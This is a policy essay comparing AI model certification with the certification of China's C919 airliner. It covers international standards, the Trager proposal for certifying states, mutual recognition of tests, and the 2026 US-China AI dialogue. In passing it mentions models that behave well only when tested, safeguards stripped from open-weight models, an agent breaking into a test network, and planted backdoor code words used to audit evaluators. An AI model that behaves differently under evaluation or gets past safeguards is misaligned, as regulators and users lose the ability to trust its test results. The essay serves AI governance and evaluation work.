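| Feature | C919 | Closed AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | China, Europe and the US use nearly the same code | Each government tests for different dangers | Same problem |
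| Fixed design | Yes, with controlled changes | The developer can change it overnight | The original is fixed, but anyone can alter a copy |
| Evidence outsiders can get | Whatever COMAC and the CAAC share | The model's answers, and more if the developer agrees | The whole model, but not the story of its training |
| Accident record | Known number of flights, visible crashes | Only the developer can count the uses | Nobody can count the uses |
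| Frequency of change | Years | Months or less | Months, and old versions stay in use |
| Control at the border | Strong | Moderate | Very weak |
| Who bears the harm | People on board and below, so far mostly in China | People in any country | People in any country |
| Private gatekeepers | Airlines, lessors, insurers | Cloud companies, business customers | Hosting companies, but users can do without them |

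### No shared list of requirements

The three airworthiness codes are similar partly because regulators agree on what they want to prevent, such as a wing breaking. Governments agree much less about AI. The American threshold for a "covered" model concerns hacking and is classified, China's assessment is mostly about content, and the European Union starts from the amount of computing used in training. A chatbot that avoids Chinese politics could do well in the Chinese assessment, but American officials would call that censorship, and better engineering won't settle the disagreement.

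The two governments have more in common on hacking and weapons, since neither wants an attacker to shut down its power grid with a chatbot's help. But they would still need to agree on a pass mark. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and no international rule determines whether that is acceptable.

### A design that does not stay fixed

Every C919 has to match the approved design, so a test on one aircraft is evidence about the others. Testers of a closed model have no such assurance, because the developer can change its filters, instructions or tools without changing the model itself. Such changes can be important to regulators. The government let Anthropic bring back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 because the company had added new filters. A customer can also create untested risks by connecting a harmless chatbot to the customer's own payment system. A useful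 certificate would therefore have to cover the model together with its filters, instructions, tools and connections to other systems, and the developer would have to report changes to any of these.

People can modify copies of an open-weight model without changing the original file, and nobody inspects the modified versions. The two House committees found that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars. By contrast, a C919 would lose its certificate of airworthiness if an airline rebuilt it with different flight computers.

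New models also arrive too quickly for aviation's methods. Under the US–China aviation procedures, even a design change that affects no safety element can take seven weeks (35 working days) to approve. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a few partners in late June 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra about 20 weeks later, in mid-November. A seven-week wait would have taken about a third of that time, and many generations of models would come out during a review as long as EASA's. Foreign testers would have to start before a model was finished and reuse most of their work on the next one.

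### What a foreign tester can see

An open-weight model is easier to check than an airliner in that its developer doesn't have to cooperate. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented computers without DeepSeek's help, but EASA can't check the C919 unless COMAC provides the aircraft and the records.

But aircraft regulators also want development assurance, which for critical software includes tracing the code back to written requirements. No one can do this for a large AI model, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a computer adjusted during training. Even an inspector inside an AI company would not find the kind of evidence EASA expects from COMAC.

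A model might also behave well only when it is being tested, whereas a wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and American regulators did not expose this until 2015. A developer could train a model to do the same, or training could produce this behaviour unintentionally.

### Why a clean record means less

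AI models collect experience much faster than aircraft. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million requests in a day and none of the answers causes serious harm. The calculation used for the C919's flights would then put the chatbot's rate of serious failure below about one in 33 million, with 95 percent confidence. The C919 needed nearly three years of flights to reach an upper limit of one in 14,000.

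The calculation assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, but attackers deliberately send requests that don't. Ordinary users may never type an unusual prompt that gets past the safeguards, but once somebody posts it online, thousands of people can use it within hours. Weather and worn parts cause aircraft failures at a fairly steady rate, whereas people who find a way to make an AI system fail can repeat it as often as they like.

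The count of harmful answers is also unreliable. Airliner crashes become public, but a criminal who gets a model's help with an attack has no reason to report it. And a model's safety record covers only one version. Three safe years with the C919 are evidence about the C919s flying next year, but a safe year with GPT-5.6 is much weaker evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

### An airliner stops at the border

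In 2015 Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh after an airliner leaving the Egyptian resort crashed in Sinai. Trager and colleagues cite this as an example of how one country's decision can work within an international system. Airlines complied because aircraft can't land at an airport such as Gatwick without being noticed.

If Germany banned an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, a student in Munich with a one-gigabit connection could still download the one-terabyte file in a little over two hours. Banks and hospitals would obey the ban because they have lawyers and auditors, but criminals would not, so the ban would mostly remove the users least likely to cause harm.

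Closed models are easier to take out of service than airliners. Each country had to ground the 737 MAX separately, but Anthropic switched off two models for the whole world by itself. Foreign governments cannot rely on this, because only the developer and its home government can have a model switched off everywhere. Germany could block a closed American model at home, though some users would disguise their location. But it could not stop someone in another country from using the model to attack a German company.

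### Who pays for a mistake

The best reason to trust the C919's certificate is that China would suffer most from a bad one. That reason is weaker for AI because its harms can cross borders. Trager and colleagues give the example of a biological or chemical weapon that someone designs with AI in one country and releases in another. A model might also cause harm abroad without a criminal directing it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a British test network without help, so an agent that pursued its task recklessly might break into a real network in another country.

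A government's decision to order an extra safety review can depend on how much of the harm would fall at home. Suppose the review would cost the home economy $1 billion in delay and prevent $4 billion of expected harm worldwide. If 90 percent of that harm would fall at home, as with an airliner on domestic routes, the review would prevent $3.6 billion of domestic harm, and the government should order it. If only 20 percent would, the review would prevent $0.8 billion of domestic harm, and a government that counts only its own losses will skip it.

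The share of harm that falls at home is probably not that low for either the United States or China, because each uses its own models heavily and criminals can attack the developer's own country too. A smaller state with a successful developer would be more tempted to leave other countries to deal with the harm.

### Cloud companies in place of lessors

Lessors worry about the C919's resale value, but few users of AI models have to think about reselling them. Airbnb, which used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, could switch to another model if a regulator objected. The lack of foreign approval therefore harms a Chinese AI developer much less than it harms COMAC.

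Cloud companies could fill some of this gap by refusing to host models that haven't been independently evaluated. This would affect most businesses, because few of them own enough hardware to run a large model. Insurers could also refuse to cover losses from models that haven't been evaluated. Private companies already do some useful checking. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the hole in Fable 5's safeguards. But Amazon also sells AI, and if a company in that position rejected a rival's model, buyers would have to ask whether it did so for safety or for profit.

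### The same conflicts in Washington and Beijing

The comparison works better for governments than for machines. The CAAC answers to leaders who wanted the C919 to succeed, and American officials are also far from neutral about their own AI companies. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has spoken for the American side in the AI talks with China, called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). An official who believes that will find it hard to delay an American model for another month of tests.

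Unlike China with COMAC, the US government does not own OpenAI or Anthropic. The two companies compete with each other, and the government did take Anthropic's best models off the market in June. But foreigners would have trouble relying on either government's word. A regulator in Brazil, for example, cannot read China's report on flight 5735 or the American testing framework.

Both countries also have home markets large enough to sustain their developers. Europe still has more influence over American AI companies than over COMAC, because the AI companies already have European customers to lose. But EASA can refuse the C919 without much harm to European airlines, which can buy from Airbus. If the AI Office withdrew every leading American model, European companies would have to fall back on Mistral or Chinese models. The AI Office can therefore credibly threaten one American developer at a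 time, because that developer's customers could move to a rival, but not all of them at once.

Safety and trade motives are mixed in AI, as they are in aviation. Washington used export law to stop Fable 5. China's commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI technologies to their export-control list, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries' stated reason was that AI might escape control or spread improperly. Either government could be sincere, but each measure also keeps valuable technology from a rival, so other countries can't tell how much safety motivates it.

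### Certifying states instead of models

Trager and colleagues propose a system that would rely on trade to make governments supervise AI properly. It would work as follows.

1. States set up an International AI Organization, which agrees minimum standards with national regulators, companies and outside experts.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law. One version would require licences for large training projects, for the companies that run them and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The report suggests 10^24 calculations as an example of a "large" project, a tenth of the European Union's later threshold for systemic risk.
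3. The organization audits the states. It checks whether a state has the right laws and can enforce them, and certifies the state if it does. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Certified states refuse to import AI products if any of the AI behind them comes from an uncertified state.
5. They also stop exporting advanced chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.
6. After some years, a state can keep its own certificate only if its law includes these import and export limits.

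The last step is the cleverest because the trade limits would apply automatically, and countries would have to cooperate to avoid them. International punishments often fail because each country hopes that another will take on the burden of imposing them. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with trade provisions are more likely to achieve their aims, but they admit that the stricter system could collapse if a few large markets left it.

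The report's evidence from other fields is encouraging but inconclusive. By its count, airliner accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when countries founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though traffic grew enormously. Jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts were introduced over the same period, so ICAO can't explain the whole decline. A closer parallel is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well states fight money laundering. By the report's figures, 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012.

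The C919 shows a gap in the proposal. China does well in ICAO's audits, but they don't establish whether a particular aircraft is safe, and the new organization's certificate would have the same limit. It could show that a state had a competent AI regulator, but the regulator could still miss a dangerous fault in the newest model from the country's most important company, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Alongside audits of states, there would need to be something like validation of particular models. Trager and colleagues do allow for states running their own checks on other countries.

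The import limits would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can see that a crate contains a Chinese engine, but can't tell from a shipment of Italian shoes that the shoe company used an uncertified model to write its ordering software. The proposal acknowledges that software is harder to control than goods. The limits would probably work for AI services and for large companies that have to keep records, but fail for most other products.

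### What critics would say, and the replies

As of 2026, governments still have no settled standard for AI certification. Trager and colleagues argue that states can begin where they agree, and that some tests, such as checking whether a model gives instructions for a terrorist attack, need little secret knowledge. This is reasonable for a first standard, but certification would then cover only the easy tests for some time, and politicians might describe a certified state's models as safe in general.

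Secrecy is harder to deal with. Suppose an American company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. An international inspector would need to know this, because a limit based on computing power would then miss dangerous models. But the inspector could also take the secret back to their own country. Under the proposal, only national regulators would inspect companies, and the international body would audit the regulators. For the secrets that standard-setters still need, the proposal suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets a few staff see intelligence from governments and punishes leaks. The proposal says the leading states will probably hold back some information anyway.

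The suspicion has some basis. In July 2026, former American officials argued that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a good argument for an American audience, but it can also give Chinese officials who read it grounds for suspicion.

The 2023 proposal would leave military AI outside the system entirely and treat military agreements as a separate, slower task. This leaves a larger gap than it does in aviation. The Chicago Convention also excludes military aircraft, but a fighter is a different machine from an airliner, whereas an army can use the same AI model as a bank. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its survey because civilian AI laws often exempt it and many of the military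 rules are unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a country has no rule on a military use of AI or just hasn't published it.

A club of friendly states could move faster than a worldwide body, since its members would trust each other with more information. But if an American-led club refused to certify China, China could offer its AI partners a certificate of its own, much as the CAAC has sought acceptance of COMAC's aircraft one country at a time. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July 2026, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Trager and colleagues suggest a common minimum for everyone, with stricter rules inside a club. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, however, said in September that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

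The remaining problem is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that should restrain it. The proposal would put technical experts, civil society and states without leading AI companies on the board. It also includes the option of reserving seats for the most advanced AI states, which might otherwise stay out. Those seats would go to the United States and China, the two countries with the most to gain from lenient audits of their own regulators. A rule that no state votes on its own certificate would help, but the two could still agree to be lenient with each other.

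### Should states accept each other's tests?

Under a mutual recognition agreement, two countries would accept each other's AI evaluations instead of repeating them. Trager and colleagues describe a precedent in electrical goods. The International Electrotechnical Commission has testing bodies review one another's work, then forbids countries from testing the same product again, so that nobody can use a second test to obstruct imports.

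Aviation regulators rely on each other because repeating years of test flights would be very expensive. Copying this for AI would probably be a mistake at present. Repeating a hacking test on a model may cost a few hundred dollars, and the British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch. Repeating tests is also useful while they are immature, because a second laboratory may use better prompts and find an ability that the first missed. Governments would gain more by sharing their methods and results while continuing to test for themselves.

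Recognition makes more sense for inspections inside companies. Anthropic can give six people from METR free access to its offices, but it could hardly do the same for inspectors from 30 governments, and each extra inspector adds to the risk of a leak. One trusted team could examine the training records and internal warnings for all of them. EASA missed the 737 MAX's fault because it looked mainly at what others had pointed out, so each government would need to know how the team chose what to examine.

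Before relying on a foreign tester, a government could check how good it is by hiding a harmless fault in some copies of a model (for example, a code word that makes the model ignore its instructions) and counting how many the tester finds. A tester that finds all 20 of 20 hidden faults could still be missing up to 14 percent of such faults, at 95 percent confidence. To show at the same confidence that it misses fewer than 5 percent, it would have to find 59 out of 59. This would take a lot of work but could be done within months for an AI model, whereas aviation regulators can't plant 59 faults in airliners.

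### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing on it (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). China did make commitments at the summit on American soybeans, energy and aircraft (Asia Times, 2026). Specialists consulted by Stanford University's DigiChina project were unsure how promising the new channels for dialogue were (*What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*).

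The two governments got further in Washington in September. On the 26th, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one calls it AI. The White House had said the leaders agreed on Trump's term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This difference is small, but the two governments will find it harder to write a shared technical standard than to choose a name.

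Bessent gave the most detail in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) shows that Bessent discussed AI alongside a Board of Trade seeking lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The two sides exchanged jet engines for magnets in 2025, so officials could plausibly trade an AI concession for a lower tariff.

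Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which does not mention testing. AI chips and export controls remained in dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

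The two countries' AI dialogue has not yet reached the stage of their 2005 aviation agreement, which at least committed their regulators to study each other's systems. So far, the dialogue commits them only to talk, not to accept or even read each other's evaluations.

The incident channel could be useful sooner, but its AI warnings would need to be as specific as the FAA's directive after the first 737 MAX crash. Each would need to give the model, the version, what it did and how to block it. By 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

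The American and Chinese governments would also have to overcome a reason to stay silent that aviation regulators rarely face. If a Chinese model breaks into a Chinese power company, warning Washington might protect an American one, but it would also show a rival how to attack China's grid. The two governments will probably report incidents to each other only when both are exposed and a fix already exists. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) similarly reports that experts saw room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the mistrust.

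### Testing together before trusting each other

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that China and the United States should next use their AI talks to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A joint test would be an easier start, because neither country would have to change its rules.

CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each test the same two open-weight models, one from each country, with the same prompts and time limits. Because both models would already be public, neither side would have to reveal how its companies train them. The two sides would then compare scores and investigate any differences. If CAISI found that a Chinese model could build a working attack and the Chinese laboratory did not, both would learn about each other's methods as well as the model. They should leave out their most advanced hacking tests, from which the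 other side could learn new attacks. The British and American institutes have shown that joint testing works between allies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, cites their joint test of OpenAI's o1.

A shadow evaluation, like the one planned for the ARJ21, would go further. Engineers from each country would follow the other country's regulator through one assessment. This is unlikely to happen soon, because the American hacking tests are classified and China probably wouldn't let American officials watch it assess political content. The two sides could instead choose a narrower subject, such as whether a model helps with biological weapons, and let observers see the questions the regulator asks but not the most dangerous answers.

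The ARJ21 exercise came too late to shape the C919 and apparently produced no published conclusions. An AI version would have to finish in months and examine a regulator's methods, because these last longer than any model. The two governments should also agree beforehand to publish what the observers concluded. Otherwise Vietnam or Brazil would know only that American and Chinese officials had met, which would not help them decide whether to trust a model from either country.
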